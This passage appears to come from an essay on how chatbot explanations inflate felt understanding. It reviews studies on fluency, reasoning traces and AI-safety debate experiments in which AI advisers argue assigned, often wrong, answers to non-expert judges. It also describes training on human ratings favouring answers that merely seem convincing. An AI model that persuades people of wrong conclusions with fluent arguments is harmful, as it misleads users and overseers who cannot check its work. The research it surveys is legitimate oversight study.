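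Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also tested a remedy with 244 physics students. All of them watched a physics video, and some then had to apply its content to a new situation. Those who did had a weaker illusion of understanding immediately afterwards, by about 0.7 standard deviations. In both of the paper's experiments, learners who already knew less were more prone to the illusion, so people who ask chatbots about subjects they don't know may be especially prone to it too.

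### Is the sense of understanding a guide to truth?

Philosophers of science have argued about this feeling because scientists rely on it too. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, holds that it is a poor guide, based partly on historical evidence. Ptolemy was sure that the earth was at the centre of the universe, and alchemists presumably felt that their explanations fitted neatly.

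The rest of Trout's evidence comes from psychology. He thinks the sense of understanding is a kind of confidence, and that two well-known biases, hindsight and overconfidence, help to produce it. In a study of hindsight, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the outcomes they thought had happened. An explanation also starts from a known outcome, so it can make the outcome seem obvious. In a 1977 study of overconfidence, when people gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answer was right, they were right only 73% of the time.

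This evidence is weaker than Trout takes it to be. He claims that the sense of understanding isn't even positively correlated with good explanation. But in the same study, people who gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 were right 85% to 90% of the time. They were badly overconfident, but their most confident answers were also their most accurate, so their confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Trout grants that the feeling has sometimes accompanied very secure explanations, such as Darwin's account of the origin of species. To know how often the feeling is right, we would have to count its successes as well as the famous mistakes.

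Stephen Grimm defends a middle position, which *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) summarises as the "conditional reliability" of the feeling of understanding. People tend to feel that they understand something when it fits with their other beliefs. The feeling is a fairly good guide when those beliefs are accurate, but it can mislead even a careful thinker when they are false. This explains how Ptolemy could be misled even if his mind worked well. It also explains why two-year-olds do well in experiments where they work out which blocks set off an unfamiliar machine, since they have no false beliefs about the machine.

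Grimm adds that the person must use good data and use it properly. He imagines someone who gives a new cold remedy to 100 people, sees them all recover within a week and concludes that it works. She should have asked how long people take to recover without it, and she would have found that it is also about a week. Ruth's position is worse, because the chatbot did give her a comparison group and she couldn't see what was wrong with it.

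On Grimm's view, we can check a feeling of understanding by reviewing the beliefs behind it. An epidemiologist could do this for step seven, but Ruth has no beliefs about counting patients' time to review. When someone can't check an argument, Grimm and Trout therefore give much the same practical advice. The feeling might be reliable, but the person who has it can't tell whether the conditions for its reliability hold.

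Other philosophers distinguish more sharply between understanding and the feeling of it. De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, accused Trout of dismissing understanding itself as irrelevant to knowledge. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout called this a misinterpretation. They are closer on the feeling of understanding than this exchange suggests. In the 2009 volume, de Regt argues that scientists' skills in building and using theories matter, but that the feeling of understanding has no role in knowledge. Peter Lipton disagrees in the same book because he thinks the feeling can guide scientists towards better explanations as well as reward them for finding one.

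In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) proposes that we often use a sense of clarity as a sign that we have thought about a question enough. We need some such sign because nobody has time to investigate everything fully. We keep looking while something confuses us and move on once it seems clear. This habit is reasonable for people with limited time, but it means that anyone who can make a bad argument feel clear can get us to stop before we find the flaw.

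Nguyen explains that real understanding feels good because it lets people see how facts fit together, explain new cases and pass the explanation on to others. A manipulator can offer a system of ideas that gives people the same feelings more easily. A conspiracy theory does this by explaining every disagreement as the work of the same hidden enemies. An institution can do it by replacing something complicated, such as a country's quality of life, with a single score. The "29%" in step seven may have had a similar appeal for Ruth, since it reduced a difficult study to one figure.

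Nguyen presents the idea that clarity ends inquiry as a plausible hypothesis and asks for more empirical work on it. Scharrer and colleagues' results fit it well, because people who read easier texts felt less need to ask an expert. But these results are self-reports. A stronger test would vary how clear a claim is, give people a way to check it, and count how many do.

If the hypothesis is right, someone who says that an argument was perfectly clear might have stopped looking for problems because it felt clear. So we should not assume, as we naturally would, that she looked for problems and found none.

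### The case for trusting ease

Reber and Unkelbach give the best defence of ease as a sign of truth. They ask how likely a statement is to be true, given that it is easy to process. Writing $T$ for true, $F$ for false and $E$ for easy, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)+P(E\mid F)\,P(F)}$$

They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that encountering a statement makes it easier to process whether or not it is true. Then $P(E\mid T)$ and $P(E\mid F)$ are equal and cancel out, leaving $P(T\mid E)=P(T)$. So if most statements that people encounter are true, most statements that feel easy through repetition are also true.

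People don't believe every easy statement. In one experiment with difficult statements, they accepted about 59% of those they had seen half an hour earlier. If a share $t$ of easy statements is true and people accept a share $j$ of them regardless of truth, the share of correct judgements is

$$tj+(1-t)(1-j)=\tfrac12+2\left(t-\tfrac12\right)\left(j-\tfrac12\right)$$

People judge more than half of easy statements correctly whenever $t$, the share that are true, and $j$, the share people accept as true, are both above one half. In Reber and Unkelbach's example, 90% of easy statements are true and people accept 60% of easy statements, so they judge 58% correctly, which is somewhat better than guessing.

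Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is realistic to assume most of what we hear is true, because speakers usually say what they believe. They cite a study of cancer information that found errors in under 2% of what it checked, both on Wikipedia and in a professional database. They also suggest that a particular truth is likely to come up more often than a particular falsehood. For example, people who are wrong about the height of the Great Pyramid will not all give the same figure, so any one wrong figure is likely to come up less often than the correct one.

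The defence supports only a limited use of ease. If repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, ease can't help people tell which of the statements they have met before are true. It helps only by marking a statement as one they have met before, and such statements are mostly true. In the example, someone who ignored ease and believed every statement she had met before would be right 90% of the time.

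There is some reason to think true statements are easier to process than false ones. Topolinski and colleagues found that people process groups of three words more easily when the words share a hidden connection, even when they don't notice it. True statements have to be consistent with one another, and a false one may clash with something the person knows. If that clash makes the statement harder to process, difficulty is a useful warning that it may be false. Reber and Unkelbach mention this possibility, though they knew of no direct evidence that repeated falsehoods are harder to process.

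They also accept that the defence fails where people spread false claims on purpose, as in marketing and political campaigns. Whether the defence holds depends on the source, so we have to ask how a particular source came to produce arguments that are easy to follow.

### When a writer is selected for being easy to follow

Suppose that people write 1,000 arguments, and 700 reach the right conclusion. Readers find 60% of the right ones easy to follow but only 30% of the wrong ones, because wrong arguments more often contain something that doesn't fit. That gives 420 easy arguments that are right and 90 that are wrong. An easy argument therefore has an 82% chance of being right, compared with 57% for a hard one. These numbers are invented, but if real arguments followed this pattern, ease would be some evidence that an argument is right.

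Now suppose that only the easy arguments reach readers. They are still right 82% of the time, so the selection has raised the average accuracy. But readers can no longer use ease to find the 90 wrong ones, because every argument they see is easy.

A writer can also make the arguments easier by rewriting them with shorter sentences, familiar examples and a confident summary, which work just as well for wrong arguments as for right ones. If the writer revises all 1,000 until 95% of both the right ones and the wrong ones are easy, 665 of the easy arguments are right and 285 are wrong. An easy argument is now right 70% of the time, the same rate as for all 1,000. Readers who go by their old experience will still expect easy arguments to be right 82% of the time.

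Ease might even become a sign of error. A writer who cares only about convincing people can leave out complications that an accurate writer has to keep. Nguyen makes this point about manipulators, who have an advantage because they don't have to get things right. Suppose the rewriting makes 95% of the wrong arguments easy to follow but only 80% of the right ones. An easy argument is now right 66% of the time, and a hard one 90%.

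| What happens to the arguments | Easy and right | Easy and wrong | Chance an easy one is right | Chance a hard one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody selects or rewrites them | 420 | 90 | 82% | 57% |
| Only the easy ones reach readers | 420 | 90 | 82% | Readers see none |
| The writer makes all of them easier | 665 | 285 | 70% | 70% |
| The wrong ones are simpler to make easy | 560 | 285 | 66% | 90% |

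Step seven shows how a wrong argument can be easier to follow than a correct one. The chatbot said in one sentence, with one percentage, that the drug cuts deaths. An accurate account would have had to explain immortal time bias. Many readers would find that account harder to follow, and it would not give them the answer they wanted.

Nobody has to intend any of this, since a misleading feature can spread, as Nguyen notes, simply because people keep copying the systems that have it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. When raters can't check an answer, they have to judge it by how clear and convincing it seems, so training will favour whatever produces that impression. Developers can counter this by having experts or automatic tests check the answers, which could make a chatbot's easy-to-follow arguments right nearly all the time. The checking would then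 give readers good reason to trust those arguments, but the arguments would feel just as easy to follow without it.

Experience can change how people interpret ease. Unkelbach (2007) showed people statements whose truth they knew. All the easy-to-read statements were false, and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, people were more likely to believe new statements that were hard to read. They also applied the lesson to repeated statements, although the training had varied only the colour of the text. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the lesson was harder to teach when the training used repetition.

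Unkelbach's participants could learn because they knew which statements were false. Ruth is unlikely to get such feedback. If her father takes the drug and lives another five years, she won't know whether it helped him, and she will have no reason to trust the next clear argument less.

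## Do AI explanations raise felt understanding more than understanding?

Ruth asked for her explanation and read it in a chat window. Earlier research found that people tend to overrate their understanding more when they search for explanations online. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment on whether the same happens when people ask a chatbot.

### The same text with and without a chatbot

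In the experiment, 102 university students saw four questions and predicted how well they could explain the answers. One group first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had controlled in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing to read. All the students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

The chatbot group's ratings fell the most between the prediction and the later self-rating. Its members also wrote less accurate explanations than students who read the same texts without a chatbot, according to human coders and computer measures such as similarity in meaning.

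Both groups read the same words, so the difference between them must come from something about getting the text through a chatbot, not from its content, length or readability. Asking a question may feel like doing some of the work, or people may have read less carefully because they could ask again. Students may also have felt they understood more because the chatbot seemed to know the answer, as people did when they heard that scientists understood a made-up phenomenon. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

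It is also unclear whether the chatbot raised felt understanding at all, because the chatbot group's ratings could fall further even if both groups started with the same prediction. Suppose both groups predict a 5 out of 7. The students who only read the text then write decent explanations and lower their rating to 4, while the chatbot users write worse ones, notice this, and lower theirs to 3. The chatbot would have reduced what students learned without reducing how much they first thought they had learned. That would be just as bad for anyone relying on the first rating, because a 5 from a chatbot user would mean less understanding than a 5 from a reader.

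The study is small, with about 34 students per group if the groups were equal. A comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it isn't enough to estimate how much chatbots in general mislead people.

### Leaving some of the work to the person

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbots, with 85 participants who each used one. The standard chatbot gave complete answers. The second asked people to explain its answer in their own words and then corrected them. The third raised counterarguments and plausible mistakes. The fourth gave hints and withheld the solution until the person had made an attempt.

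In the first task, participants discussed a university-level concept with the chatbot until they felt they understood it, for up to eight minutes. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded out of 3. The second task was a puzzle about coins and a balance scale, graded out of 4.

People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on average, but their average grade was 1.90 out of 3. They averaged 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, and both grades were the lowest of any group. People who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but earned a higher grade, 2.36.

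If we convert both scales to run from 0 to 100, the standard group had a rating of 91 and a grade of 63, while the explain-back group had a rating of 83 and a grade of 79. The gap between rating and grade was 28 points in the standard group and 4 in the explain-back group, and higher grades account for about two thirds of that difference. The direction of the difference is more informative than its size, because there is no reason to equate a rating of 5 with full marks, and a harder question would have widened the gap for everyone.

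The four groups' grades on the concept task did not differ significantly, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain there. The puzzle gives firmer evidence, since people who got hints outscored the standard group by 1.14 standard deviations, although the other two groups' gains were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hints may not explain the whole difference, because the standard chatbot also gave longer answers and only the other three offered quizzes and summaries. Nobody in the study learned without AI, so it can't show whether a complete answer from a chatbot misleads people more than one from a textbook.

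The concept task fits Nguyen's idea that people stop inquiring once something seems clear, because the instructions told participants to continue until they felt they understood. With the standard chatbot, people rated their understanding highly but scored less than two-thirds of the marks. People also skipped some of the help designed to prevent this. The counterargument chatbot offered about 2.5 quizzes per task, but participants answered 0.8 on average.

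### Showing the AI's reasoning

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. Developers sometimes show users the trace or a summary of it. In principle, this gives users something to evaluate.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and required them to consult an AI on each. Some people saw only the AI's answer, some saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and others saw the full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose five problems the AI got right and five it got wrong, so someone who accepted every answer would score 5.

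| What people saw | Score out of 10 | Their own estimate | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 | 0.289 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 | 0.296 |
| Full trace, then answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 | 0.342 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because GPT-5 gave the answers in both. The summaries made people trust the AI more and enjoy the session more, but did not significantly change their scores or their estimates of those scores. So the reasons in the summaries didn't help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

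This result also counts against a simple version of the worry that explanations inflate people's confidence. People overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems when they saw only the AI's answers, and the summaries did not significantly increase this.

People who saw full traces solved 0.7 fewer problems than the answer-only group but gave almost exactly the same estimate of their performance. They seem not to have noticed that they were doing worse. The traces came from another model, gpt-oss-20b, so the lower scores could be due to that model's writing, the length of the traces or the extra button.

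Within each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. The average area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.56 and 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing. All three average Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with the AI. People who reported doing more of this overestimated their scores more. The correlation was small (0.18), but a researcher would need the opposite result to use "I checked its reasoning" as evidence of checking. Some people may rate themselves generously on everything, including their checking, which could help explain the correlation but would not make their self-reports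 more reliable.

People who enjoyed the session more also overestimated more. The researchers suggest that a pleasant, fluent exchange makes people think they are doing well. This is plausible given the research on ease, but the researchers did not assign enjoyment at random, so people might instead enjoy a session more because they think they are doing well.

### Where people's estimates come from

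An earlier study suggests that these estimates may mostly reflect people's opinion of the AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 LSAT problems with ChatGPT. On average, they solved 12.98 and estimated that they had solved 16.5. Before starting, they had predicted 15.96, so working through the problems hardly changed their average estimate. They thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7, but it averaged 13.65.

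Someone who believes ChatGPT is nearly always right and mostly accepts its answers can estimate their score without remembering how any of the problems went. This would explain why average estimates were around 80% in both studies, though neither tested the explanation directly.

If it is correct, the size of the overestimate depends on how good the AI is. Had ChatGPT solved 17 of the 20 problems, the same people could have accepted its answers, estimated 16.5 and looked well calibrated without evaluating its reasoning any better. In the same way, an inaccurate estimate can come from using an AI on problems chosen because it fails half of them.

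ChatGPT users in this study solved about 3.5 more problems on average than an earlier sample of 3,543 people, who averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI. The ChatGPT users thought they would have solved 11.6 alone, so they believed ChatGPT had added 4.9. On this rough comparison, AI help raised both real and perceived performance, but perceived performance rose more. The two samples came from different studies, which could account for part of the difference. A second experiment with 452 people found the same overall pattern. It had its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment.

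Individual results varied a lot around these averages. The paper describes some participants as very accurate in judging their performance, although Aalto University's article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, says that people "all overestimated" it. People were a little more confident when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77). Those who claimed more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate slightly more.

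People could score higher with ChatGPT by copying its answers, so researchers have to test them without it to measure their understanding. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT improved students' maths performance by 48% while they had it, but students who had used it did 17% worse than a control group in exams. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a similar decline among students who had practised with unrestricted access to a chatbot, and adds that the students did not recognise the decline.

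### Following the argument or following the machine

Someone who says "I followed the AI's reasoning" might mean that they saw why its conclusion was justified, or that they saw how the AI reached it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested only the second kind of understanding.

The researchers took reasoning traces that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple maths problems. To find out which sentences the model relied on, they deleted one sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed people the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it.

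The 80 participants each answered 50 questions and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody got more than half right. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. How well participants expected to do did not predict their accuracy.

In one of the questions, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious choice of an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. When the researchers removed the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to something else.

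The obvious choice is reasonable, because that sentence does support the later one. Deleting it probably made no difference because the original problem also gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still get it from there. A reader could therefore judge every step of the maths correctly and still fail this test. A counterfactual definition of evaluation has the same difficulty with beliefs that have several sufficient supports.

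People were also right more often about DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than Qwen-3 (21%), so the overall figure of 29% may not apply to other systems. The study is good evidence that people misjudge how these models use their own text, but not that they misjudge whether an argument is sound. Soundness is the important question for Ruth, because the error in step seven would be just as serious if she knew exactly how the chatbot had produced it.

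Researchers distinguished seeing an explanation from understanding the system behind it before chatbots became common. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. The study included 40 people in moderated sessions and another 107 online. For each borrower, an explanation showed how much each fact, such as credit history, contributed to the prediction. People felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. Explanations of single cases can leave out how facts combine in other cases, so a person may understand each explanation and still not know how the model works.

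### Explanations that people would rate highly

Developers often judge explanations by how plausible, coherent and easy to understand they are. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations that score well on these qualities help with decisions. The same group had earlier found that AI-written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5. The new experiments produced explanations by the same method and tested whether they helped a judge assess the forecasts.

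The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the study is weak evidence about human readers. Its design would be worth repeating with people.

In one experiment, judges had to say how large the error was in a given week's forecast. All saw the underlying data. Some also saw the explanation for that forecast, and others saw one written for a different week, which could not help them.

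| What the judges saw besides the data | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| An explanation for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Confidence rose slightly with the right explanation and nearly as much with the wrong one, although the second increase was not quite statistically significant. If people responded the same way, their confidence would partly reflect the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the right explanation.

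The explanations did the clearest harm when the researchers corrupted the data behind the forecasts. The judges recognised 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it were normal, much as the chatbot described the study in step seven. They also raised the share of sound forecasts that the judges accepted from 95% to 98%. So the explanations mostly made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable.

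There is some evidence of a similar problem in people. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's incorrect recommendations without improving how well the people and the AI performed together.

### Explanations that did help

Eleftheriou and colleagues describe several AI explanations that have improved people's reasoning or learning. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people became better at spotting flaws in reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions instead of telling them why a conclusion did or didn't follow. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had an AI predict the answer a person was likely to give and explain how its own answer differed. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.

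The clearest case of feelings and test results improving together is TutorLLM, a tutoring system that tracks what each student knows and adapts its explanations. Students who used it were more satisfied and did better on quizzes. Satisfaction is not quite felt understanding, but the result shows that people can both like an AI's explanations and learn from them.

Questions alone are not enough, since Blasco and Charisi (2024) found that they may engage students more without helping them learn more. The successful systems also seem to direct people to something they would otherwise have missed, such as a flaw in the reasoning or a mistake they were likely to make. A rating of understanding can't show whether this happened, because a student who learned a lot from a good tutor and one who read a smooth but incomplete answer might both rate their understanding 5 out of 5. A researcher would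 need a test to tell them apart.

A chatbot could also have given Ruth the question about step seven that she would not have thought of, but only if it had identified that step as the weak point.

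## How well does confidence track truth when people judge AI arguments?

Measuring how well a person's confidence tracks the truth takes many judgements, not just one like Ruth's 80%. Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI systems have collected such judgements. They expect these systems to know things their supervisors don't, so they ask non-experts to judge arguments about questions the non-experts can't settle alone.

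In these experiments, a person called the judge reads or questions the arguers, then decides which answer is right. The judge lacks either the text the question is about or the expertise to answer it, and so cannot check at least part of each argument. The experimenter knows the right answer and can compare the judge's confidence with the truth. A close match wouldn't prove that judges had evaluated the arguments, but a poor match would make confidence a weak sign even that they were right.

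### One adviser or two

Most of these experiments use one of two set-ups. In consultancy, one adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions, but the adviser keeps defending the same answer. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers, and each can attack the other's case. Proponents of debate hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

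Ruth's conversation was more like a consultancy, because she heard from only one adviser, with no opponent. But nobody had told her chatbot which answer to defend, and ordinary chatbots are right much more than half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried both set-ups with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite both reliable articles and misinformation, and the judges had to rely on what the advisers told them.

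The 68 judges came from a pool of 650 people. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed, for example, that the virus was man-made. In each session, a judge first said whether a claim was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds of argument and answered again. The researchers collected 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes. Comparing the judges' first and second answers shows how the arguments changed their accuracy and confidence.

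### More confident, but no more accurate

| Set-up | Right before | Right after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |

The judges would have scored 0.25 by ignoring the arguments and saying 50% every time. They scored worse than that after hearing a single adviser and slightly better after a debate.

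Consultancy worsened the judges' Brier score, raising it by 0.069, almost entirely because their confidence fitted the answers less well. They were right about as often as before, and the part of the score that depends only on accuracy rose from 0.237 to 0.240. In debate, a little over half of the improvement came from judges being right more often, and the rest came from better-fitting confidence.

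Even after debate, the judges' confidence was not very useful. Someone who said 70% for every claim would have scored about 0.21, better than the judges' 0.231. Nobody could have known in advance to say 70%, but the comparison shows that the judges lost more through miscalibration than they gained by being surer of some answers than of others. They were overconfident in both set-ups, especially when they gave a confidence above 80%.

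The confidence scale may have made all four Brier scores look worse than they should. A judge guessing between true and false has a 50% chance of being right, but the scale went down to 0, and some judges started below 40. A judge who chose 20 probably meant "I'm more or less guessing", but the Brier score counts that as a 20% chance of being right. This can't easily explain why consultancy made the score worse, since the judges used the same scale both times. If consultancy moved judges away from the bottom of the scale, this problem should have made their second score look better.

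Rahman and colleagues also report accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, and we can use their figures to count how often judges changed their answers. In consultancy, where judges heard from one adviser, they changed their answer in 164 of the 448 sessions, 79 times from wrong to right and 85 times from right to wrong. In debate, where they heard from two, they changed their answer in only 117 sessions, about 74 times from wrong to right and 43 times from right to wrong. Changes in consultancy were therefore about as likely to be for the worse as for the better, while most changes in debate were for the better.

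The judges were somewhat sensitive to the truth. Consultants who argued for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong one, while those who argued for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who had started with the right one. Judges who started out right may have had better grounds for resisting, which could explain some of the difference.

Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a consultancy also became 20 points more confident on average, compared with about 10 points after a debate. The likely reason is that they had usually heard new arguments for their false belief, and nobody had told them what was wrong with those arguments. In 39 of the 48 consultancy sessions where these judges stayed wrong, the consultant had argued for the answer they already believed.

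Rahman and colleagues report this result only for judges with mainstream views. Among sceptical judges, the clearest difference was that those who stayed right gained more confidence from debate (about 17 points) than from consultancy (10). After consultancy, sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, while mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. So we shouldn't assume that one-sided advice harms everyone's judgement equally.

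A judge's initial confidence also did little to predict whether the final answer would be right. In debates, judges who started below 40 were right 77% of the time at the end, compared with 71% of those who started above 70. In consultancy, judges who started with the right answer were less likely to end with a wrong one if their initial confidence was high. They switched to a wrong answer in 27% of the cases where they had started with strong confidence, compared with 41% where they had started with low confidence.

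Practice and selection could account for part of debate's advantage over consultancy. All the judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The chosen judges began the debates with nearly the same accuracy and Brier score as in the consultancies, so they don't seem to have known more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at following arguments. The damage done by consultancy is more certain, because it was measured by comparing judges' answers before and after the same sessions.

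### The same judges with a better adviser

How overconfident these judges looked depended partly on how often the consultant was right, as with people's estimates of their scores with ChatGPT. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, but only 37% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

If the same judges responded in the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of cases (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%). A judge who always reported 80% confidence would then look almost perfectly calibrated, but would be no better at telling a good argument from a bad one. With an adviser who was right half the time, the same judge would be right only about 60% of the time and would look badly overconfident.

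In reality, people who knew their adviser was so reliable would probably agree with it more often, and so be right even more often.

People's performance when the adviser is wrong is a better test of whether they can spot a bad argument. When the consultant in this study was wrong, judges favored the consultant's answer 39% of the time at the start and 63% of the time at the end.

### Earlier evidence from human and AI debaters

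People's opinions about COVID-19 influence how they judge arguments about it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by asking about science-fiction stories that the judges had never read. The advisers could read the story and show the judge short excerpts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges gave a probability for each answer every round and decided when to stop. The scoring rewarded them for reporting the probabilities they actually believed, and they learned the right answer after each session.

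Most of the advisers were people, including members of New York University's debating team. In some sessions GPT-4 took their place. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was as follows:

| Set-up | Sessions | Judges right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
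| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

The judges did best in debates between people, but even there they were overconfident in the answers they were most sure of. When they reported at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time, so they made more than twice as many mistakes as that confidence implied. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in these debates and overconfident when they consulted a person.

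With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate had almost no advantage in calibration. The 0.11 figure is therefore evidence about judging people's arguments, not AI arguments. The difference between 0.11 and 0.17 may also be partly due to sample size. Chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy when each bin has few judgements, and the debates between people had the most sessions.

The GPT-4 debates look even worse on another of the study's measures, the logarithm of the probability that a judge gives to the right answer. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who moves from 50% to 99% on the right answer gains about 1 point, but one who moves from 50% to 1% loses about 5.6. Judges gained 0.09 points per round from debates between people and 0.00 from debates between copies of GPT-4. They were right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates, but their losses from mistakes roughly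 cancelled their gains from right answers.

GPT-4 debated worse than the students did. It kept repeating quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. Judges were also right more often when it argued for a wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for a right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for wrong answers deceived the judges 40% of the time. Today's models argue much better than GPT-4 did, so the human consultants in this study may be a better guide to what current models can do.

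Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each mistake. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either adviser could answer the other. Nguyen's idea about clarity would predict this. But judges also lost points for every extra round, so some may have stopped early to save points.

### When confident judgements were mostly right

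*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that confidence can be informative. The experiments used stories from the same collection, with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements about 47 questions. Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% without any arguments.

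In one version of debate, the judges read a finished transcript and could not ask questions. When the researchers dropped judgements with confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. If accuracy in these debates was 88% overall, the judges must have been right on only about 77% of the less confident judgements.

Confidence therefore helped separate correct judgements from incorrect ones, so an organisation could accept the confident judgements and send the others to an expert. Khan and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Counting every vote equally also raised accuracy, but by less.

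These judges had advantages that Ruth lacked, including verified quotations. The software checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. In a survey partway through the project, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers tested the importance of quotations only with AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo was least accurate when it saw the advisers' arguments without quotations and most accurate when it saw only quotations.

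If people respond the same way, the confident judges may have been right mainly because they had seen decisive evidence that they could trust. The advisers' prose may have helped little, or even made judging harder. A judge who has seen a verified quotation that settles the question can also check at least part of the argument.

Quotations would have helped Ruth much less. An accurate quotation from a story can settle a question about its plot, because the text determines what happens in the story. But the mistake was in the Ontario study itself, so an accurate quotation would only have confirmed that the study reported a death-rate ratio of 0.71.

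It is easier to estimate how much an opponent helps, because the consultancies used the same judges and quotation system as the debates. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Their confidence was also better calibrated in debates, and debate was more accurate at every confidence cut-off tested. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get important evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent can supply that evidence without being asked. An opponent might have told Ruth how the researchers counted the days before a patient's first prescription.

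Confidence may not be informative even when an AI has to argue against an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. The researchers had deliberately slanted most of the debates, and accuracy did not rise with confidence. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, but there were only 107 of them, so their true accuracy could be somewhat above half.

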